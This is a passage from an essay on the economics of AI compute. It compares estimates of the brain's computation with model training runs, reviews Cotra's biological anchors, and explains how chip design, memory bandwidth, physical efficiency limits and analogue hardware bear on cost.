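The whole brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling by volume gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. This is about 100 times what a million PDP-10s could do, so Moravec had raised his estimate since 1976.

The weak step is the scaling by volume. Moravec also says that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000, giving 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second. He supported his higher, volume-based estimate with Deep Blue, which played chess about as well as the world champion with the equivalent of 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that a champion could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody knows the real fraction.

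Moravec predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second in the 2020s. At its release price, an H100 cost about $3,400 per 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s of peak speed. FLOP and instructions aren't quite the same, but this is close for a forecast made 24 years earlier.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, compared several ways of making the estimate. The most direct is to add up the work of the brain's parts. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, and each carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, a range Carlsmith finds plausible.

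He gives less weight to estimates like Moravec's, which scale up from a part of the brain whose work machines can already imitate. The rest of the brain may work differently, and even the visual cortex does things that nobody fully understands. He also briefly considers estimates based on how much information the brain's parts send one another.

Physics provides a rough ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* uses at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase at most

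$$\frac{20}{1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{bits per second}$$

If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at under 10 per cent. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. But the computer would also need enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software, which may be very hard to create.

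### Thirty years of learning

Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s does about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the age of thirty. Here is the same sum across Carlsmith's range, priced on H100s at 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour:

| Brain's speed | Computation in 30 years | Cost today |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | $16,000 |
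| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | $160 million |

GPT-4.5's final training run took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by Epoch AI's middle estimate, which is 300 times the central estimate for a human upbringing and three times the highest. Even Llama-3 8B, which fits on one graphics card, took 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is about 70% of the central human estimate, yet the model clearly falls short of an educated adult.

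If Carlsmith's range is right, too little training computation can't fully explain why the best models still do worse than people at some tasks. Brains must use a better way of learning, which supports the view that ideas matter most.

The comparison with the brain is a weaker guide to what a company would have to spend. The 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP figure, like DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3, covers only the final training run of someone who already has the method.

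Learning with little computation also matters less to a company training a model than to a person. As Moravec pointed out, each animal has to learn for itself, but what one machine learns can be copied to any number of others. If 100 million people use a model that took 300 lifetimes of computation to train, each user's share of that computation is very small.

Running the copies would still be expensive, however little it cost to train the first one. At ordinary utilisation, one brain's worth of computation takes about three H100s. A million digital workers would therefore need about 3 million chips, which would cost roughly $100 billion at the release price.

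### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) used figures like these to forecast when companies could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra didn't know how much compute that would take, so she weighted several guesses based on biology.

The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, as Epoch AI explains. The evolution anchor uses all the computation performed over the course of evolution since the first neurons appeared. Another anchor gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

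Cotra put most weight on anchors that combine the brain's speed with what researchers know about neural networks:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the computation for each second of the model's experience. Cotra's central estimate was 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she thought the methods of 2020 were cruder. *H* is the horizon, or how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better. A model can learn within seconds whether it has predicted a word correctly, but might need years to learn whether it has run a company well. The last term is the number of trials of this length, which grows with the number of parameters *P*, here about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>.

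| Anchor | Training compute, with the methods of 2020 |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, before allowing for cruder methods |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP |

The combined forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) attributes the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well, but she expected algorithms to become only about 30 per cent more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI put the gain at 200 per cent, a threefold improvement. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet and had assumed somewhat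 slower progress than they found. She had also said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. When a later analyst put Epoch AI's numbers into an updated version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030.

The review credits Cotra with correctly predicting that progress would be smooth and would follow compute. The anchors have been less accurate. Training runs passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP years ago without producing anything like a human adult, so the lifetime anchor is too low for the methods available. The others may be too high. Efficiency has tripled each year for six years, making today's methods about 700 times as efficient as those of 2020. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today is therefore equivalent to about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with the 2020 methods assumed in the table. That is well below the short-horizon anchor, yet models trained at this scale can often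 finish a day's skilled programming.

Cotra judged human technology to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a reader's objection that this estimate came from comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are very weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

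### What evolution had already worked out

A baby is born with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution to learn well, and the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of a human upbringing doesn't include that evolution. At the prices used above, the 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP that Cotra estimates for evolution would cost more than a billion times what the world economy produces in a year.

Engineers needn't repeat evolution's search, which is a very inefficient way to look for intelligence because it makes random changes and selects for reproduction. Moravec argued in 1976 that octopuses, birds and mammals had each evolved clever brains separately, which suggests that intelligence isn't so hard to find. McCarthy warned against taking evolution as a guide at all, since a designer can use mechanisms that evolution could never reach.

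The genome also limits how much evolution could pass on. It holds a few billion bits, less than a gigabyte. If each synapse stores a byte, as Moravec assumed in 1998, an adult brain holds 100 terabytes, at least 100,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't encode anything like a fully trained network, so it must encode a learning procedure, some built-in drives and a rough plan of the brain. This helps the case for cheap AI because the missing idea might be fairly short, though it could still take a long time to find.

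### Does a child learn from less data?

Large language models train on far more words than a person hears growing up. English conversation runs at about 2.5 words a second, according to Cotra. At that rate, someone who heard it without a break for sixteen hours a day would have heard about a billion words by the age of twenty. DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly 11 trillion words, about ten thousand times as many. Real children hear much less than sixteen hours of speech a day, so the actual ratio is higher.

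Children also see, touch and move things. At Moravec's figure of ten million detections a second, one retina would deliver about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> detections over the same twenty years, or nearly 300 for every token in V3's training text. By that count, the child has received more data than the model was trained on.

I don't think this removes the puzzle. Most of what the eye sends is repetitive because one moment looks much like the next, while text contains many facts and arguments that other people have already worked out. People blind from birth also learn to talk and reason well. Children can choose what to try next and see what happens, which probably makes their experience more useful than the same amount of passive watching.

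The comparison is also unfair to models because V3 can answer questions about nearly every subject in many languages, which no person can do. Some of its extra training text is needed for that breadth. But Sutskever was talking about how quickly and reliably a teenager learns a new skill, and breadth doesn't explain why a model should need so many more examples to do that.

### Intelligence on a graphics card

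Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, drew a much bolder conclusion in 2025. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its whole surface. People invented both farming and rockets with the same brain design, though evolution could hardly have prepared it for either. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that language models lack it, so their makers compensate with vast amounts of compute and engineering.

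Byrnes guesses that an AI with this core could match a person, at human speed, on something like a single gaming graphics card. It would need a thousandth of the training compute that language models took in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a thousandth of that would cost about $32,000 at the prices above. Byrnes expects a few researchers experimenting with small models to find the method. He thinks getting from its first impressive results to superhuman ability would then take perhaps 30 person-years of work at most. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to train such a system.

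This would settle the question of capital investment, at least for training, but the hardware estimate is at the optimistic end. A gaming card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory. Storing a byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take the memory of more than a thousand H100s, so Byrnes must be assuming that a program could store what a person knows in thousands of times less memory.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that such valuable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years, but says it happens, and gives wheeled suitcases as an example. Cheap compute is also new. Until recently, a researcher who needed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to test a brain-like method could not have afforded it, whereas a start-up with $1 billion could now pay for about 600 such runs. Past failure to find the algorithm is therefore weaker evidence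 against its existence than it seems, though this argument is weaker if the method needs as little compute as Byrnes thinks.

He also argued that language models learn mainly by imitating people, and so would struggle to get far beyond existing human knowledge. That argument now looks weak, because models also learn from graded attempts at tasks, and the best can solve research-level problems in mathematics. His test was harder in some ways, since he wanted an AI that could found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. But present methods have gone further than his argument suggested, which makes a missing core seem less necessary, even if a cheaper method exists.

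Knowing that brains work helps engineers much less than knowing that a rival's model works, because DeepSeek published its design and a follower can train on a leading model's answers. Neuroscientists have to work out how the brain computes from the outside, and they may need better ways of thinking as well as better instruments. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, yet the methods failed to explain how it processed information. Biologists have had a wiring diagram for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

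## How far can today's kind of AI chip be improved?

If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule (the energy one watt delivers in a second). An H100 at full speed performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, roughly 35 times fewer. Nobody knows how to build a brain, so most of the effort goes into improving today's kind of chip.

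### Why neural networks suit GPUs and TPUs

A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list. To get each new number, the chip multiplies each input by a separate parameter and adds up the results. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs needs 64 million multiplications per token, and about as many additions. The outputs don't depend on each other, so the chip can work on all of them at once.

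A GPU spreads this work over many fairly simple cores. An H100 has 132 cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, and its successor, the B200, has 148, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, part of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers.

Google's TPU is simpler still. Its main part is a systolic array, which is a grid of small units. Each unit multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes the total on. *Why Systolic Architectures* (Kung, 1982) compares the flow of data through such a grid to blood circulating from the heart, and the division of work to a car assembly line.

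Suppose a tiny layer has two inputs, 5 and 6. Its first output is 2 × 5 + 3 × 6, and its second is 4 × 5 + 1 × 6. The chip first loads the parameters into a two-by-two grid, with 2 above 3 in the left column and 4 above 1 in the right. The inputs then enter from the left, one step apart, and the totals move down:

| Step | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top unit: 2 × 5 = 10, passed down | Idle |
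| 2 | Bottom unit: 10 + 3 × 6 = 28, the first output | Top unit: 4 × 5 = 20, passed down |
| 3 | Free for the next inputs | Bottom unit: 20 + 1 × 6 = 26, the second output |

The chip fetched the number 5 from memory once and used it twice. In a real TPU the grid is 128 or 256 units wide, so the chip uses each input that many times per fetch. This saves a lot of energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and that reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes some 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it.

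A systolic array is most efficient when it processes inputs in large batches. By the formula in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018), a grid *N* units wide processes a batch of *B* inputs in 2*N* + *B* steps. If *N* is 128, one input takes 257 steps, but 1,000 inputs take 1,256, or about 1.3 steps per input. Google's first TPU, deployed in its data centres in 2015, had 65,536 of these units, according to Jouppi (2021), one of the chip's designers. Nvidia later added circuits to its GPUs that multiply matrices in a similar way.

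Using fewer bits for each number also makes chips faster. In long multiplication, four times as many digits means sixteen times as many small products, and multiplier circuits grow in the same way. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors and a 16-bit one about 4,800. In practice, halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the data it has to move, but there is little room left to reduce the number of bits further.

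### Waiting for memory

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives the H100's peak speed as 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and the speed at which it reads from its high-bandwidth memory as 3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it must therefore do

$$\frac{989 \times 10^{12}}{3.35 \times 10^{12}} \approx 295\ \text{operations per byte}$$

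When a model writes text for one user, it uses less than 1 per cent of the H100's arithmetic capacity, because the chip has to read all the parameters again for every new token. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so it does only one operation per byte it reads.

The remedy is to serve many users at once, since the chip can read a parameter once and use it for everybody's next token. Here is the calculation for a model with 30 billion parameters, which take up 60 gigabytes and just fit on one H100. It assumes that the chip reaches its peak speeds and rents for $2 an hour:

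| Users at once | Time to read parameters | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9 ms | 0.06 ms | 56 | $9.95 |
| 32 | 17.9 ms | 1.9 ms | 1,800 | $0.31 |
| 295 | 17.9 ms | 17.9 ms | 16,500 | $0.03 |
| 1,000 | 17.9 ms | 61 ms | 16,500 | $0.03 |

Up to 295 users can share the chip, with each extra user adding almost nothing to the cost. Beyond that, the chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit and everyone's answers slow down. A provider with plenty of customers can therefore produce a token for about a three-hundredth of what it would cost someone renting the same chip alone. This is a strong reason to run inference in large data centres.

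The table leaves out the KV cache, the data a transformer stores about the earlier tokens in a conversation. Users can't share a cache, and the chip has to read each user's cache again for every token it writes to that user. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a realistic example, in which a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serves Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to read them. Each user with an 8,000-token request adds about 280 megabytes of KV cache.

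For requests of that length, adding users raises the rack's output until there are about 870. At 25,000 tokens, the gains stop at about 130 users because each request needs much more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips (Nvidia's generation after the H100) sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens. AI agents often need long requests because the requests include a record of the agents' earlier work.

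Software can recover some of the idle time. A model can process all the tokens of a user's request together, so reading a request is mostly limited by arithmetic, while writing the answer is limited by memory. Providers can therefore have a rack read new requests while it writes answers to earlier ones. They can also use a small model to guess the next few tokens and have the large one check them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this makes writing about three times as fast, and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 once reading is included.

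The memory bottleneck affects pretraining much less, because the chip uses each parameter to process thousands of tokens every time it reads it from memory. Reinforcement learning is affected more, which helps explain why Denain and Wu assumed such low utilisation for that stage.

### Paying for memory

The bottleneck is reflected in component costs. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of these costs rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025. The latest share could be as low as 54 per cent or as high as 73 per cent if every error in the estimate ran in the same direction. The silicon that does the arithmetic accounted for only 13 per cent, so component costs would fall by only about an eighth if it were free.

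The four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that the four companies bought over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Only three manufacturers make most of this memory, and prices jumped in early 2026 when they couldn't keep up with demand.

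Designers are responding by putting more and faster memory beside each chip. Epoch AI finds that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips sold since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, while their total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

### Digital alternatives to the GPU

Four companies have departed from the GPU in different ways. Google's TPU has relatively few, large computing units and very little control circuitry. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes a version in which a single control core directs 2,048 small arithmetic units and four systolic arrays. This design saves space and energy, but the chip is poor at calculations whose steps depend on the data. Google also connects each TPU directly to only four or six neighbours, whereas Nvidia can link up to 256 H100s so that each can reach any other in a single hop. Google's arrangement is much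 cheaper to wire and lets it join 8,960 chips in one machine, though data may have to pass through several chips to reach its destination.

Amazon's Trainium is also built around systolic arrays. Like the TPU, it is mainly a way for a cloud company to get matrix multiplication without paying Nvidia's prices. Epoch AI compares the peak performance that a dollar buys, with the H100 at its 2025 price counted as 1:

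| Chip | Designer | Performance per dollar, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.76 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.38 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.88 |

Google's chip scores two and a half times as high as Nvidia's latest, the GB300, at least partly because Epoch AI measures their prices differently. It uses the market price for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. Nvidia's gross margin has recently been 70 to 75 per cent. If the GB300 earns a similar margin, it would score 8 or 9 at cost, higher than either rival. A good part of today's hardware bill is therefore profit, and competition could reduce the bill without any advance in engineering.

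Cerebras and Groq make a bigger change by keeping a model's parameters on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic. This kind of memory is much faster, but each bit takes up far more space. Chipmakers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of chips, but Cerebras leaves it almost whole. Its WSE-3, announced in 2024, has 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer and can read it at 21,000 terabytes per second, about 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its own memory. Even so, storing DeepSeek's V3 at one byte per parameter would take 16 wafers. Cerebras's systems also draw more power than GPUs when idle, so they save energy only if they are kept in heavy use.

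Groq uses small chips with no high-bandwidth memory. Caballo Compute's *InferBench*, an anonymous benchmarking site and a weak source, lists each chip as having about 230 megabytes of memory, which it can read at 80 terabytes per second. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters needs about 300 of these chips. Each could read its share in 3 microseconds, so even if they worked one after another, reading the whole model would take under a millisecond, plus the time to send data between chips. The same read takes 21 milliseconds on an H100. The user gets a very fast answer, but the provider has to buy about 300 chips to hold one fairly small model.

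Nvidia has begun to make more specialised chips. In 2025 it announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for reading long requests, a task that needs a lot of arithmetic but can use slower, cheaper memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) predicts that data centres will mix several kinds of chip, because the balance between arithmetic and memory varies so much from one AI agent's work to another's.

### Who uses which chips?

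None of these designs has displaced the GPU. Nvidia's chips made up more than 66 per cent of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But a company can train a frontier model without them, since Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, double the computing power it shipped in the previous quarter.

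OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia, but announced in January 2026 that it would add 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras to give users faster answers. Chinese models run on a mixture of chips. Nvidia says several American companies serve DeepSeek's V4-Pro on its Blackwell chips. Huawei's chips were reportedly used in training V4.

So far, the most radical digital designs have been used mostly for inference, where speed can justify a higher price. The leading developers still train their models on chips that multiply large matrices and keep their data in high-bandwidth memory.

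### What a dollar buys each year

The average performance per dollar of all the AI chips that companies bought has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023 (90 per cent interval 36 to 66 per cent), a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip doesn't score higher merely by using numbers with fewer bits.

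Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown by about 32 per cent a year. The longer trend is probably the safer guide, because the three-year record covers little more than one change of chip generation.

Blackwell also shows that chip designers now have to find gains beyond smaller transistors. It uses nearly the same manufacturing process as the previous generation. According to Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200*, Nvidia instead joined two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, and made them work as one GPU.

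Growth in peak arithmetic speed probably understates recent progress in inference. In one year, the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold because newer chips have better memory and faster links between them. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports that, in a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, Blackwell systems served far more agents per megawatt than systems of the H100's generation.

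Even the faster trend is much slower than the growth in frontier developers' training compute, which has been about 5-fold a year. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, the remaining factor of 3.4 has to come from bigger budgets, longer runs or better utilisation. A developer that kept its spending constant would need about four years to get the fivefold increase that frontier developers have been getting each year.

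### The physical limit

Engineers will eventually reach a limit on how far they can improve today's kind of AI chip. For decades, smaller transistors worked at lower voltages, so a square millimetre of chip used about the same power however many transistors it held. Jouppi says this ended around 2004. Since then, packing in more transistors has tended to make chips run hotter.

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how efficient conventional chips could ever become. Nearly all present chips use a technology called CMOS, which computes by charging and discharging tiny transistors and the wires between them, and loses almost all of that energy as heat. The energy of one operation is therefore

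$$E = Q\,n + c\,L\,n\,V^2$$

The first term covers the transistors and the second the wires. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range for the best chip that anyone might build:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| *Q*, energy to switch a transistor | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules |
| *n*, transistors switched (and wires charged) per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| *c*, capacitance of the wire (the charge it stores per volt) | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre |
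| *L*, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| *V*, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower limit on *Q* comes from Landauer's principle, plus a margin to keep random heat from flipping the transistor. The energy lost in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would reduce it by a factor of 12. But at very low voltages, transistors leak current and make errors. With every quantity in the middle of its range, the wires use about as much energy as the transistors.

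Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation takes about 16 times the energy, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times what the H100 achieves. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the one-standard-deviation range is roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

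That leaves more room than people might expect. The central limit is about six times the efficiency of a brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, though well below that of one that does 10<sup>17</sup>. AI chips have been doubling their efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take 21 years from the H100's release in 2022. (Epoch AI also describes the trend as 40 per cent a year, which is somewhat faster and would take 16 years.)

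But Ho and colleagues counted only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, not those that lead to memory, and this omission could matter more than any of the ranges in the table. At 5 picojoules a bit, reading a byte takes 40 picojoules. An H100 has to do 295 operations for each byte it reads to stay busy, so the reading adds 0.14 picojoules to each operation, about as much as the arithmetic uses. If arithmetic became 207 times as efficient and memory didn't improve, the total energy per operation would fall by only about half.

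Better efficiency would also save less money than these figures suggest. Ho and colleagues calculated that a $30,000 H100 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Energy would become a major part of the cost only if chips became much cheaper. The estimate applies only to the present kind of machine, not to chips that use analogue circuits to compute inside memory or chips that compute with light.

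### The risk of specialised machines

Making chips more specialised is one way to get closer to the limit. Stanford CS149 (2025), a university course on parallel computing, roughly estimates that a GPU is 10 times as efficient as an ordinary processor, a TPU 20 times, and a chip that can do only one fixed task 100 to 1,000 times. But the designer of a fixed chip has to predict correctly which task will be needed, and AI companies have lost large bets of this kind before.

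In the early 1980s most AI researchers worked with rules and logic, often in a programming language called Lisp. Companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, expensive computers with circuits designed for that language. By the end of the decade, ordinary workstations ran Lisp well enough for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent about ten years and some $400 million on parallel computers for logical reasoning. The project produced working machines, but few people wanted them, because cheaper general-purpose chips had caught up and researchers were losing interest in rules and logic.

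Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, points out that researchers had most of the algorithms needed for neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but that the processors of the time were very bad at multiplying large matrices. Specialised computers didn't help, because their designers had mostly built them for logic. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

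Video game players paid for the development of GPUs, which happened to be good at the arithmetic that neural networks need. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs. AlexNet, which convinced much of the field of the value of neural networks, took less than a week to train on two gaming cards that had sold for about $500 each.

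Hooker worries that today's chips make it harder for new ideas that don't suit them to succeed. Her main example is the capsule network, an image recognition design meant to better represent how the parts of an object fit together. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of its steps aren't matrix multiplications. The example shows that such ideas are slow to test on today's chips. It doesn't show that capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware, which Hooker acknowledges is hard to establish for any idea.

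The transformer also seems to have succeeded partly because it suits a GPU much better than an LSTM does. But hardware can't be the whole explanation, because Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours and still found the transformer well ahead.

In 2020 Hooker also thought that the next breakthrough might need an entirely different combination of algorithm and hardware. The advances since then have come on chips that multiply matrices, which weakens the forecast. But we would expect the same pattern if researchers only pursued ideas that suit the chips they have.

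Chips built for matrix multiplication have at least proved a much safer investment than chips built for Lisp. Google had TPUs in its data centres two years before anyone published the transformer, and later versions of the design run transformers very well. A chip that could run only transformers would be a riskier investment. Hooker cites a cost of $30 million to $80 million and two to three years to develop a new chip, and a rule of thumb that it pays off only if it is used for more than three years. A company that starts on a chip now must therefore guess what models will look like around 2030. Someone whose idea depends on a calculation other than matrix multiplication must either demonstrate it on hardware that runs it badly or find an investor to pay for a chip before there is much evidence that the idea works.

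## Could a different kind of hardware lower the cost?

Investors have already funded several companies developing unusual chips, which compute with electric currents, pulses, light or random noise. Most of the claims for these chips concern energy. Naveen Rao's start-up Unconventional AI, for instance, aims to cut the energy that AI uses by a factor of 1,000. 최 (2026) reports in *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 '언컨벤셔널 AI'* that Rao thinks energy has become the basic constraint on AI and that raising electricity generation by 10 to 20 per cent would take twenty years.

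Free electricity would cut the annual cost of a typical data centre by only about 7 per cent, so more efficient chips would save a much smaller share of the cost than of the energy. They would also need less cooling and fewer substations, and a site with a limited power supply could do more work. But most of the cost is for the chips. New hardware would lower the total a lot only if it were also cheap to make relative to the work it does, for example by replacing the expensive high-bandwidth memory in today's accelerators.

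### Multiplying with resistors

An analogue chip represents numbers by continuously varying quantities, such as voltages. In analogue in-memory computing, the chip stores a layer's parameters as the conductances of a grid of tiny resistors, meaning how easily each one lets current through. The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance (Ohm's law), so each resistor does a multiplication. Currents that flow into the same wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law), so each wire adds up the products.

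Take the tiny layer that illustrated the systolic array, with inputs 5 and 6 and outputs 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 and 4 × 5 + 1 × 6. The analogue chip puts 0.5 volts on one row and 0.6 volts on the other, and uses conductances of 2, 3, 4 and 1 microsiemens:

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Row at 0.5 volts | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 microamps | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 microamps |
| Row at 0.6 volts | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 microamps | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 microamps |
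| Total current | 2.8 microamps | 2.6 microamps |

These currents stand for the correct answers, 28 and 26. A larger grid does all its multiplications at once, and the parameters never move.

Real resistors are less exact. If the conductance of 3 is really 2.9, the first answer comes out as 27.4. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) lists the main problems with one common type: the devices differ from one another, their resistance drifts over time, the circuits add noise, and repeated rewriting wears the devices out.

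The chip also has to convert its output currents back into digital values. Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall", named after the analogue-to-digital converter, where this step takes more energy and space than the analogue computation. A grid of 64 by 64 resistors does 4,096 multiplications but needs only 64 conversions. A larger grid would do more multiplications per conversion, but its wires would be longer, and their resistance distorts the result.

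Resistors are slow to rewrite, so a practical system needs at least one for every parameter. In 2023 IBM researchers reported in *Nature* that they had run a speech recogniser with 45 million weights on five analogue chips. A chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about four times the H100's peak at 8-bit precision. At 9 million weights per chip, however, a trillion-parameter model would need about 110,000 chips.

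### A 70,000-fold saving on one step

*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea et al., 2025) reports a much larger gain. It presents a circuit design for attention, the step in which a GPU must reread its stored record of earlier tokens, called the KV cache, for every new token. The circuit would keep the cache in "gain cells", tiny capacitors whose charge controls a current, and do the multiplications in those same cells.

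Gain cells can be rewritten quickly, which attention requires because the cache changes with every token. They also leak, and the silicon version loses most of its charge in about 5 milliseconds. The circuit avoids ordinary converters by passing results on as pulses of varying length, and a simple counter measures the final pulses.

Leroux and colleagues estimate that the circuit would use 70,000 times less energy than an H100 and be 100 times as fast. They simulated the circuit in detail but did not build it. In their 2024 preprint of the same title, which compared the circuit with two other GPUs, they measured the GPUs' energy by running only the attention step and subtracting the power that each GPU drew when idle.

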